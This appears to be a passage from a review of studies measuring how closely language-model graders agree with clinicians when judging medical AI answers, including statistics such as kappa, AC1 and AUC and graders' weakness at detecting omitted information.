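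*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to graders that give a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unacceptable answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the grader does no better than guessing.

F1 for a single category can rise without the grader getting any better at distinguishing answers in that category from the rest. Suppose 77 of 100 answers are incomplete and a grader flags answers as incomplete at random. If it flags a fifth of the 100 answers, its precision is 0.77, its recall is 0.20 and its F1 is about 0.32. If it flags four fifths, precision stays at 0.77, but recall rises to 0.80 and F1 to 0.78. AUC is 0.5 in both cases because it depends on how the grader ranks the answers, regardless of the threshold it uses to flag them.

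When DeLucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B worked examples and told it to look for omissions, its F1 for detecting incomplete HealthBench answers rose from 0.42 to 0.75, but its AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. Flagging every answer as incomplete would have produced an F1 of 0.87, because 77% of the answers were incomplete. Macro F1 gives some protection against rewarding that strategy, which would score only 0.44.

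AUC measures how well a grader ranks answers, regardless of its cut-off for passing them. A grader can rank answers perfectly and still pass nearly all of them because its cut-off is too low. Anyone who plans to act on the verdicts needs to know the cut-off and the recall at that cut-off.

### Comparing the grader with other clinicians

Whether a kappa of 0.5 between a grader and a clinician is poor depends on how well clinicians agree with each other on the same answers. When Pakull and colleagues' experts compared pairs of discharge summaries, their agreement with one another (AC1) was 0.51 on which summary was more complete, but 0.93 on a criterion called "human-written". A grader whose AC1 with the experts was 0.5 would about match their agreement with one another on the first criterion but fall far short of it on the second.

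The benchmark also depends on which clinicians take part. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), three physicians, including the author, judged whether 50 answers handled missing information appropriately. Kappa was 0.88, 0.59 and 0.47 for the three pairs. Afrasyab attributes the 0.47 partly to the prevalence problem. But AC1 for that pair is only 0.50, and the two physicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 answers, so the low kappa seems to reflect mostly real disagreement.

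Most studies compare the grader with a consensus of several clinicians, which makes it unfair to use the agreement between two individual clinicians as the benchmark. If clinicians each give the right verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, two of them agree 82% of the time (81% when both are right plus 1% when both are wrong). A majority of nine such clinicians is almost never wrong, so any one clinician agrees with it about 90% of the time. A grader that was right 87% of the time would agree with the majority in about 87% of cases and appear to beat the clinicians' 82%, even though it is less accurate than every one of them.

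Researchers remove one clinician, form a consensus from the others, and measure how well the removed clinician agrees with it. They repeat this for every clinician and average the results to get the figure that the grader has to match. For the ten physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study, the mean kappa was 0.612 between pairs of physicians and 0.709 between a held-out physician and the consensus of the other nine.

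Leaving the clinician in the consensus would bias the comparison the other way, in the clinician's favor. If three clinicians are each right 90% of the time, each agrees with the majority in 91% of cases, partly because each has a vote in it. An equally accurate outside grader, which has no vote, agrees with the majority in only 88% of cases.

### Tests for replacing a clinician

Two statistical tests build on this idea and give a yes-or-no answer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one for any kind of labelling. The test needs at least three people and between 50 and 100 examples. It removes one person at a time and checks, for each example, whether the grader's label or the removed person's is closer to the labels of the remaining people. A tie counts for both. The grader "wins" against the removed person if it does at least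 as well overall, after an allowance for the higher cost of people. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

That bar may be too low for medicine, and Calderon and colleagues allow a stricter one for high-stakes uses. Rare verdicts are a problem here too. A grader that passed all 100 fasting answers would do worse than a good clinician on only about ten and tie on most of the others, so it could still meet the bar if the allowance were generous. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for data in which one label is much more common than the others.

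Their test also requires the same people to label the whole set of examples, which is hard to arrange when many clinicians label a few answers each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method repeatedly samples answers that have, for example, three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the grader's label, and measures how much the agreement among the labels changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth, so if the human labels have an agreement of 0.60, the mixed labels must have at least 0.56. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. The researchers recommend the test only where people agree at least fairly well, because otherwise there is no shared judgment for the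 grader to match.

In their standard forms, both tests need three or more human labels per answer. Many health studies, including the Mayo Clinic study of surgical patients' questions, have only two.

### Same verdicts, same reasons, same ranking

People cite a high agreement figure in support of three different claims, and it is direct evidence only for the first.

The first claim is that the grader gives the same verdicts as clinicians. Pakull and colleagues measured agreement on five-point scales with AC2, a version of AC1 that penalizes near misses only lightly. Every grader averaged at least 0.62 across all criteria, but replacing the experts with one of the better-aligned graders changed the category of 57.2% of the ratings. Agreement among graders also doesn't show that they agree with clinicians. In Afrasyab's sample, four graders from different companies all approved the same 31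 answers, and the stricter of the two independent clinicians rejected about a quarter of those.

The second claim is that the grader reaches its verdicts for the same reasons as clinicians. A clinician might fail an answer about fasting because it allows milk, while the grader fails it for not mentioning diabetes. All the statistics above count this as agreement. But if the developer corrects the advice about milk, the clinician will pass the new answer and the grader will still fail it. To test this, researchers have to collect the clinicians' reasons as well as their verdicts. DeLucia and colleagues did so, and the reasons matched fully in only about a quarter of the cases where both the clinicians and the grader called an answer incomplete.

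The third claim is that the grader puts models in the same order as clinicians would. A grader that agrees with clinicians on more answers can still be worse at this. Suppose clinicians pass 80 of model A's 100 answers and 76 of model B's. One grader wrongly passes ten of B's answers and makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the clinicians on 95% of the 200 answers but puts B ahead, 86 to 80. Another grader wrongly passes 15 answers from each model and also makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the clinicians on only 85% of the answers but keeps A ahead by the same four points.

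For ranking, the number of mistakes a grader makes matters less than whether they are spread evenly across the models. Afrasyab's four graders agreed with each other on 88% of answers on average, yet GPT-5.5 ranked second of four models when it graded the answers itself and last when Gemini 3.5 Flash graded them. With 50 answers per model, some of that difference may be due to chance. To show that its ranking is sound, a study needs clinician labels for every model it ranks and should report the grader's errors separately for each model.

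## Where graders agree with clinicians

Model graders do best when they can check an answer against something definite, such as a missing word, a patient's record or a hospital's approved advice. In several studies of such tasks, the best grader agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another.

### One missing word

MedQADE, the German benchmark by Philipp and colleagues, compares nine graders with ten physicians. Its questions are sentences with one gap, taken from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for the German state exam. The researchers give the example "The hormone that lowers blood sugar is", where the missing word is "insulin". Five models filled in the gaps, and the researchers selected 3,800 questions, which gave 19,000 answers to grade. For 80% of those questions, none of the five models reproduced the flashcard's answer exactly, so string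 matching would have marked all five answers wrong.

The physicians and the graders followed the same instructions. They used the flashcard's answer as guidance and labelled each model's answer correct or incorrect, or abstained. For a question about the universal donor's blood group, for example, "O Rh-negative" counts as correct, but "O" is too vague and counts as incorrect. All ten physicians labelled the answers to 200 of the questions. For each of the other 3,600 questions, two physicians labelled the answers, and a third was brought in if they had not reached a verdict. A third physician was needed for 2,770 of 18,000 answers, about 15%, even though each answer was only a word or a short term.

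Philipp and colleagues measured agreement on the 200 questions that everyone had labelled. They compared each grader with the consensus of all ten physicians, and each physician with the consensus of the other nine.

| Who labelled the answers | Cohen's kappa | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A physician (average of ten) | 0.709 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5 |
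| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.560 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash nearly matched the physicians. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be slightly better than a typical physician or clearly worse. The other eight graders fell short of the physicians by at least 0.09. None of the nine was its developer's strongest model, and the researchers ran most of them at their lowest reasoning setting, so a stronger grader might well do better.

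The task is also much narrower than grading advice to a patient. The grader is shown the correct word, and a one-word answer can't hide a dangerous sentence among good ones. Philipp and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to longer answers and do not establish clinical safety. They also found that four of the five graders that had answered the questions themselves graded their own answers generously, which a later section covers.

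Diagnoses are also easy to compare. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a grader's verdicts on diagnoses matched a physician's in 96.5% of 200 cases. The physician did not know whether a person or an AI had made each diagnosis. The few mismatches were mostly about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as "pneumonia" against "possible lung infection or tumor progression". The study used only one physician, so it did not measure how often two physicians would have agreed.

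### Graders rarely abstain

MedQADE instructed physicians and graders to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The physicians' median abstention rate rose with question difficulty, from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest.

Most graders almost never abstained. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers, and five others abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. The two weakest graders abstained most. Qwen3-4B's abstention rate fell from 4.9% on the easiest questions to 3.6% on the hardest, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 5.3% to 7.5%. GPT-5 Nano's rate also rose, from 0.1% to 1.4%.

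The agreement figures exclude abstentions, so physicians aren't scored on answers they felt unable to judge. The two best graders could also abstain but never did, which makes Gemini 3 Flash's 0.694 a little more impressive. But when a physician abstains, the researcher knows to ask someone else, whereas when a grader gives a verdict on an answer it can't judge well, the researcher can't distinguish that verdict from the others.

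Abstaining more often would help only if the grader abstained on the answers it was likely to misgrade. Philipp and colleagues did not test whether any of the graders did this.

### Checking a summary against the patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), from a Stanford project, describes a system that splits a hospital summary into separate statements and searches the patient's record for facts relevant to each, up to 50 in the best version. A grader, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then decides whether the record supports the statement, does not support it or does not address it. Clinicians took 1,618 hours to check the same 13,290 statements. Twenty-five clinicians labelled them, with three assigned to each statement. The majority verdict became the clinician reference, and further physicians settled the 478 statements on which the three had disagreed.

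On whole sentences from summaries written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with this reference 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with one another 84.7% of the time. On single claims extracted from those summaries, the figures were almost the same, at 88.8% for VeriFact and 88.5% for clinicians. The researchers suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this kind of fact-checking, but they base this on comparing its highest figure, which is for whole sentences, with the clinicians' highest, which is for single claims.

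Even VeriFact's eight-point lead on whole sentences is hard to interpret, because Chung and colleagues compared VeriFact with a consensus but compared the clinicians with each other. This favours VeriFact, as the previous section explained. The safer conclusion is that VeriFact is about as good as a single clinician.

VeriFact is also better at confirming true statements than at classifying doubtful ones. When at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", the clinicians agreed with one another only about a third of the time, so their verdicts are the least reliable reference for the statements that most need checking. VeriFact did worse on summaries written by hospital doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes. Its agreement on those summaries was about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts into one. Like any claim-by-claim check, VeriFact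 cannot find omissions.

Croxford and colleagues had language models read patients' notes and AI-written summaries of them, then score the summaries using the same nine-part rubric as seven human evaluators. The best model, o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human evaluators. Replacing one of the seven people with o3-mini, or adding it as an eighth rater, did not significantly change reliability among the raters.

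The 0.818 figure is the agreement between the median of the seven people's scores and the median of seven runs of the grader. Taking medians removes stray scores from both sets, so a developer who runs the grader once should expect somewhat lower agreement. The result also depends on the model and the prompt. The best prompt included five worked examples, but Genovese and colleagues note that adding examples made GPT-4o a worse grader in the same study.

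### Answers to patients' questions

In the Mayo Clinic study of surgical patients, the grader sorted exchanges into four categories by making two decisions. It first decided whether the assistant was meant to handle the question. If so, it judged whether the answer was accurate, relevant and safe. If not, it judged whether the assistant had properly declined or redirected the patient. The grader also received the hospital-approved text that the assistant had found, and could draw on a separate store of approved guidance. Collaco and colleagues refined the grader's prompt on 132 questions that physicians had invented, then left it unchanged for the 1,285 real exchanges.

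The grader agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852, which is high for this field. Of the 357 assistant responses that the physicians faulted, the grader also failed 322, a recall of 90%. It missed the other 35 and failed 50 that the physicians had accepted. In half of those 50 cases, the grader required a more specific or complete answer than the physicians did, for example about timing. Because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out, the grader put the assistant's accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%.

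Some of the 357 failures were probably easy to catch, since the physicians counted cases where the assistant found no answer. The study covers only one assistant in one health system, and the assistant and the grader ran on the same model. The 112 patients averaged more than 11 exchanges each, but the analysis treats every exchange as independent, so the published intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

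Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) graded three qualities separately in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, so their study shows how much agreement can vary even with the same graders and answers. They took 400 questions about eyes from YouTube comments and collected 6,400 answers from four models. Two graders, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, compared each answer with an ophthalmologist's reference answer, and Llama 3.3 70B broke ties. The ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology trainee then rated 640 of the answers.

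| Quality (Cohen's kappa) | Graders and ophthalmologist | Graders and trainee | Ophthalmologist and trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

The graders agreed with each doctor on accuracy and empathy more than the doctors agreed with each other. They did worse on completeness. An answer could leave things out and still count as accurate, so the accuracy figure doesn't measure omissions. The ophthalmologist had written the reference answers, which may have brought that doctor's ratings closer to the graders'. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trainee agreed with the graders more than with the ophthalmologist.

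The graders had rated only about 300 of the 6,400 answers inaccurate, so Bulla and colleagues deliberately included many of these in their sample of 640 to get a roughly even mix. This is a sensible way to test the errors the graders reported, but it gives little information about the errors they missed. If 5% of the roughly 6,100 answers that passed were inaccurate, the graders would have missed about as many errors as they reported.

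### HealthBench's check of its grader

HealthBench is a harder test because its grader sees no reference answer. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1, the original grader, against physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes this set as 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. In 94% of the cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict.

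GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". For a project with nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, *MAM-AI* (2026) tested five graders on 6,853 of the physicians' verdicts. Because most verdicts were "met", it reports agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked "not met".

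*MeditronFO* reports the same statistic as 0.672 for the physicians and 0.698 for its own grader, Gemma-4-31B. Both graders therefore agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. This comparison is fairer than VeriFact's because it compares both the graders and the physicians with individual physicians' verdicts rather than with a consensus.

But the physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, which implies that when one marked a criterion "not met", a second agreed only about half the time. They disagreed more often when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when it raised no uncertainty (13.2%) or purely medical uncertainty (13.4%). Clearer test questions might therefore make the physicians' labels a better reference.

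Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the 0.709 mostly reflects this disagreement, which limits how well any grader can score. But that limit is higher than 0.709. If every case had two physicians, a grader that matched all their unanimous verdicts would score between about 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it decided the split cases. GPT-4.1 must therefore also have got some of the unanimous cases wrong.

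A larger problem is that the check covered only the 34 general criteria. Most of a HealthBench score comes from criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, and OpenAI's set of physician verdicts includes none of these. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI Overviews in Google's search results, and 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria (85%) were of this kind.

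*MeditronFO* reports two graders' scores for answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and compares them with the scores OpenAI published for the same model, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The Consensus column uses only the 34 general criteria.

| Grader | Full test | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

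Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-4.1 give almost the same score on the general criteria, but Qwen gives scores 16 points higher on the full test and 27 points higher on Hard. Although OpenAI graded a separate set of answers from the same model, that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Two graders can therefore look equally strict on the criteria physicians checked and differ greatly on the rest.

Two newer tests provide some evidence beyond those 34 criteria. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, a panel of physicians and three graders applied 1,797 criteria to answers by Claude Opus 4.7. The graders agreed with the physicians about as well as with one another. With GPT-5 as the grader, AC1 was 0.768 on criteria for content the answer should contain and 0.920 on criteria for faults. Part of this difference may only reflect AC1's tendency to rise when one verdict is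 common, since a strong model probably commits few of the listed faults. Here the graders were stricter than the physicians in awarding points for good content.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports even higher agreement, with GPT-5.4 Mini matching trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items in English and Chinese. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5. The figure is simple percent agreement, so it would be less impressive if nearly every item had the same verdict.

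### What the successes share

Most of these graders had explicit criteria, something to check the answer against, and only a few possible verdicts, which may explain why they agreed with clinicians. Collaco and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way. The explanation is plausible, but the studies support some parts of it better than others.

Explicit criteria help a model grade more like a clinician. Genovese and colleagues describe a project in which GPT-4o graded 94 sets of medical questions and answers on scales from 0 to 3. With a basic prompt, its scores differed from the clinician's by an average of 1.20 points. The difference fell to 0.94 with examples and to 0.62 with detailed guidelines.

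Agreement on empathy may also depend on how it is defined, though the evidence is less direct. Genovese and colleagues also describe a study by Diekmann and colleagues, in which five older graders matched clinicians' ratings of empathy only 49% of the time on average. Agreement on empathy was high in the ophthalmology study, perhaps because the highest rating required the answer to acknowledge the patient's feelings explicitly, which a grader can look for in the text. The graders in that study were also newer, which may explain some of the higher agreement.

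But explicit criteria are not enough. Bulla and colleagues defined completeness just as clearly, by whether an answer addressed all, some or none of the medical questions in the patient's message, and agreement was still poor. In *MeditronFO*, two graders checked 60 of the training examples for specific kinds of fault. Each grader found three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations that a clinician had flagged. These counts are very small, but they suggest that a grader shouldn't be trusted just because it answers yes or no about a specific fault.

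The best-supported reason for agreement is that the grader has something to check against, because VeriFact varied this directly. The grader's agreement with clinicians rose as it was given more facts from the record, and was still rising at 50 facts, the most the hardware allowed. Agreement fell when a summary drew on information that the record did not contain. A record or reference answer may also help clinicians agree with one another, which makes it possible for a grader to agree with them. Clinicians who lack one often differ widely. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, against 0.47 for its panel of graders.

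The evidence for *few categories* is the weakest. Croxford and colleagues got good agreement on a rubric with nine scores. Merging VeriFact's two negative verdicts raised its agreement on doctors' summaries by 10 to 15 points, but merging categories can never lower percent agreement. When Collaco and colleagues reduced their four categories to "correct" and "incorrect", percent agreement rose only from 93.1% to 93.4%, and kappa fell from 0.852 to 0.837.

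MedQADE shows that even all three features together do not guarantee good agreement. Every grader had the same instructions, reference answers and labels, yet kappa ranged from 0.327 to 0.694. Several of the best-known figures also come from the best of several graders or set-ups. A developer who picks a different model or changes the prompt cannot assume that the published agreement still applies.

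A grader that agrees with clinicians on one quality of an answer, such as factual completeness, may not agree with them on another, such as whether a treatment is appropriate or safe. Collaco and colleagues cite a study by Williams and colleagues of answers to questions from community health workers. The best grader matched human performance on only four of 11 criteria, and the results varied with the model and the language. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions on clinical cases, cites the same study and recommends checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion.

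## What graders miss: omissions and clinical reasons

DeLucia and colleagues give an example of the most serious kind of omission in one of their grading prompts. A woman who is 34 weeks pregnant asks a chatbot what to do about itching all over her hands and feet. The chatbot replies that itching is common in the third trimester, suggests moisturizer, warm baths and loose clothing, and tells her to contact her provider if the symptoms are severe. The reply is reassuring and mostly true, but it omits that this kind of itching can be a sign of cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition that can cause stillbirth, and that she should go to hospital for tests.

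A grader can catch a false statement by checking it against a reference or what it learned in training. To catch an omission, it has to work out what a good answer would contain, detect that part of this is missing, and judge whether the gap matters. The reply about moisturizer, for example, contradicts nothing and contains no cue to consider the liver.

Language models have this difficulty outside medicine too. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether they can identify text removed from a document, and they do badly, especially when little is missing. They do much better when a placeholder marks each gap. This fits the explanation that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates pieces of text to one another, cannot act on text that is absent. Placeholders don't help in grading, because whoever inserts them must already know what is missing.

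### Scores that barely separate complete from incomplete

DeLucia and colleagues tested graders on two sets of answers to patients' questions. The first, MedExpert, has 540 answers that five models gave to 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Practising clinicians wrote the questions, listed what each answer left out and rated each omission from mild to life-threatening. The researchers called an answer complete if it had no omissions or only mild ones, and 34% of the answers were incomplete by this definition.

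The second set contains 1,281 answers from HealthBench, each stored as the "ideal" answer to a single question from a layperson. Here GPT-4.1 graded each answer against the physicians' criteria. The 77% of answers that met fewer than three quarters of the criteria counted as incomplete.

Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a model with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini then graded the answers with the three-point scale, the five-point scale and the checklist described earlier. The researchers also tried both scales with worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information. The checklist for HealthBench was the physicians' own criteria, while for MedExpert the grader had to write its own.

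| Rubric (range of AUC across the three graders) | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Three-point scale with examples | 0.52–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Five-point scale | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Five-point scale with examples | 0.49–0.55 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Checklist | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 |

Apart from the checklist on HealthBench, which is a special case, the results range from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale did best. Biomedical training did not help, as OpenBioLLM never scored above 0.59.

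Suppose a hospital uses one of these graders to choose which answers clinicians read, and accepts missing one incomplete answer in ten. The clinicians would still have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers. Reading a random 90% would work about as well, because it would include about 90% of the incomplete ones.

The graders also differed widely in how many answers they flagged. Llama flagged 4% of the incomplete HealthBench answers when using the three-point scale. GPT-5 Mini flagged all the incomplete MedExpert answers when using its own checklist, but only because it flagged nearly every answer.

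The researchers chose the cut-offs for "complete", and the paper describes them inconsistently. Its appendix gives a stricter rule, under which a complete answer has no omissions or meets every criterion. The HealthBench cut-off is already demanding if three quarters of the answers labelled ideal in the dataset fall below it. Still, a different cut-off probably would not have improved the graders' results on MedExpert. Their scores were spread about evenly across the clinicians' severity levels, so an answer with a life-threatening omission was about as likely to get a high score as one with no omission.

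### When a model makes the reference

The checklist's high AUC on HealthBench (0.85 to 0.93) comes from a circular comparison. The "clinician" score was the share of criteria that GPT-4.1 had marked as met, and the three graders then applied the same criteria to the same answers. Their AUC therefore measures how well they agree with GPT-4.1. DeLucia and colleagues recognized the problem and left these figures out of their conclusions about how well graders detect incomplete answers.

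Circularity may explain only part of the difference. Physicians had already listed what a good HealthBench answer should contain, so the graders only had to check for it, while on MedExpert the graders had to work that out themselves. A good list makes grading easier, but the study can't show how much of the high AUC is due to the list and how much to the circular reference. Separating the two would require clinicians to judge which criteria the 1,281 answers met.

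The same problem arises whenever a model produces the reference verdicts. Agreement then shows that two models reach similar verdicts, which is evidence of validity only if someone has checked the reference model against clinicians on the same task. Suppose a criterion requires a warning about cholestasis, and both GPT-4.1, as the reference model, and the grader accept "contact your provider if it gets worse" as meeting it. The comparison would count their shared mistake as a correct verdict, and it would mark down a grader that rejected the answer as a clinician would.

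Another weakness of reference answers written by models is that a second model reviewing them is unlikely to notice what they lack. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes an experiment with 240 answer keys on a non-medical task. Models reviewed each key in its correct form, with two wrong entries added, and with two valid entries removed. Qwen2.5-7B found 71% of the wrong entries but only 10% of the missing ones. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B found 38% of the missing entries, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already complete. Both models are old, and the ratio changed with a stronger reviewer, but missing entries were still harder to find than wrong ones once false alarms were taken into account.

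### Same verdict, different reasons

One of DeLucia and colleagues' examples is an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician reference and the grader both rated it incomplete, at 50% and 60% respectively. The clinician objected that it did not advise against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The grader marked it down for not explaining when to stop exercising and seek care, for instance after painful contractions, and for not mentioning conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make weightlifting unsafe.

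The grader's points are medically reasonable. But if a developer had another model rewrite the answer to address them, the new version would cover pre-eclampsia and still lack the warning the clinician wanted.

The researchers had GPT-5 Mini compare the grader's reasons for each verdict with those in the reference. Grader and reference agreed 8,725 times that an answer was incomplete. In 24.6% of these cases the grader found all or nearly all of the omissions in the reference, in 45.2% it found some, and in 30.2% it found none. This test was lenient because it did not penalize graders for listing extra gaps. When both called an answer complete, their reasons matched in only 49.4% of cases. In most of the others, the grader had listed gaps that the clinician had not, or had missed a minor one that the clinician had noted.

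The reasons overlapped at least partly in 70% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts, so DeLucia and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that most of these verdicts were coincidental. The percentages also rest on the judgments of GPT-5 Mini, which was one of the graders under test. Two of the researchers labelled some examples for its prompt, but that does not show whether its verdicts match people's.

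The paper states that the comparison of reasons excludes the circular checklist setting, which would leave at most 23,472 verdicts. But the reported counts add up to 27,135, close to the 27,315 expected with no exclusions, so the circular verdicts seem to have been included. The grader and the reference used the same criteria in that setting, so their reasons probably matched more often there than elsewhere. If so, 24.6% is too high for the other settings.

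Graders passed 8,759 answers labeled incomplete in the reference. In 49% to 77% of these misses, depending on the rubric, nothing in the grader's explanation indicated that information was missing. In other misses, the grader accepted a general "consult your healthcare provider" in place of a specific warning. Graders also failed 3,440 answers labeled complete in the reference, and in 50% to 81% of these cases they had flagged something the clinicians considered inessential.

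Worked examples and an instruction to search for gaps changed the mistakes the graders made. The share of the three-point grader's misses in which it detected no gap fell from 77% to 50%, but the share in which it detected the gap and classed it as minor rose by 27 percentage points. Requiring more specialist detail than a patient needs also rose from 15% to 34% of its false alarms. The difficulty is therefore partly one of clinical judgment, since a grader that finds more gaps still has to distinguish the dangerous ones. This may also be why the graders in the ophthalmology study agreed with doctors less on completeness than on accuracy.

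### Newer graders and lists of facts

DeLucia and colleagues did not use the strongest graders of 2026, so newer ones might do better. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a related task, checking clinical notes of the kind that AI software writes from a recorded consultation. The lead author works at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output. For each of 495 pairs, the researchers took a complete note and made a flawed copy by removing a fact (293 pairs) or by adding or altering one (202). A grader read the transcript and one note at a time, and the researchers recorded how often the flawed copy got the lower score, counting a tie as half.

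| Share of pairs scored in the right order (0.50 is chance) | Added or altered fact | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, eight grading set-ups | 0.79–0.94 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the same set-ups | 0.95–0.96 | 0.55–0.68 |

Both graders were good at finding false content and poor at finding gaps. That is discouraging for health answers, because checking a note should be easier than checking a health answer. The transcript contains every fact that the researchers removed from the note, so the grader doesn't need medical knowledge to find the gap.

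However, GPT-5.4 had to answer without reasoning first. On a smaller set of notes, letting it reason raised one set-up's score for detecting missing facts from 0.57 to 0.67. Its detection of false content also improved, so the gap between the two kinds of error remained.

Asking the grader about one fact at a time brought a bigger improvement. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and the grader then decides whether the note contains each one. This raised the result on the smaller set to 0.79. Giving the grader a similar list but still asking for one overall score reached only 0.63, so most of the benefit came from the separate verdicts. HealthBench uses a similar method, except that physicians write the list.

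In everyday use, a grader sees one note and has to decide whether to flag it. Two methods tested this way both missed most omissions. A version of the list method that flags a note only when a critical fact is missing caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told GPT-5.4 to make the list itself and gave it time to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

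Both methods almost always missed the omission when a fact was removed from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The list method was also worse than ordinary grading at detecting false content, since a note with an invented symptom can still contain every fact on the list. On 261 notes from commercial products, wrong flags rose to 22.4% for the list method and 44.2% for the single prompt. These notes counted as clean only because an earlier audit had found nothing wrong with them, so some of those flags may have been right.

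This study may also be circular, because the list method resembles the way the researchers built their test, and the same model extracted the facts for both. Fox and colleagues answer that a cruder list method, with its own prompts and a different model extracting the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the list method and the best ordinary grader disagreed, without revealing which had given which verdict. The physician agreed with the list method every time. This is useful evidence, but the sample is small and the physician is one of the paper's authors.

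An answer to a patient has no transcript to draw on, so the list has to come from medical knowledge. DeLucia and colleagues' graders wrote their own lists for MedExpert and did no better than chance. A newer model might write better lists, but neither study tested this.

Clinicians also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted. The physicians caught planted errors at about the same rate, so unlike the graders, they were not especially weak at finding omissions. But a clinician who writes a reference after one quick reading is still likely to miss some.

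### Errors outside the reference answer

A grader given a reference answer can check for specific content, but it may then neglect the rest of the text. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, when they turned multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers as correct or incorrect, using the official answer as a guide. To check its grading, six medical experts graded answers from four models, also using the official answer. After excluding invalid questions and one expert whose verdicts were outliers, the researchers had 743 answers to compare.

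The grader accepted 270 answers and the experts accepted 220, with a kappa of 0.649 between them. These figures imply that the grader and the experts agreed on about 84% of the answers, and that the grader accepted roughly 80 that the experts rejected and rejected roughly 30 that the experts accepted.

The experts' kappa with one another was 0.921, but comparing the grader with that figure overstates the grader's shortfall. The figure is based on only 15 control questions per expert and excludes the expert who disagreed most.

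A senior physician then reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers contained the expected content but added something wrong. Others used medical terms that do not exist, including Polish–English hybrids, or used real terms in the wrong sense. Lasik and colleagues report that the experts took these errors into account, while the grader relied more on overlap with the official answer and often missed mistakes in the rest of the response. An answer could therefore pass if it named the right diagnosis but added a false statement about it.

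The official answer was also sometimes too narrow. With the multiple-choice options removed, some questions could sensibly be read in more than one way, and a model could answer a reading the exam writers had not intended. An expert can recognize such an answer as valid, but a grader that looks for overlap with the official answer is likely to mark it wrong.

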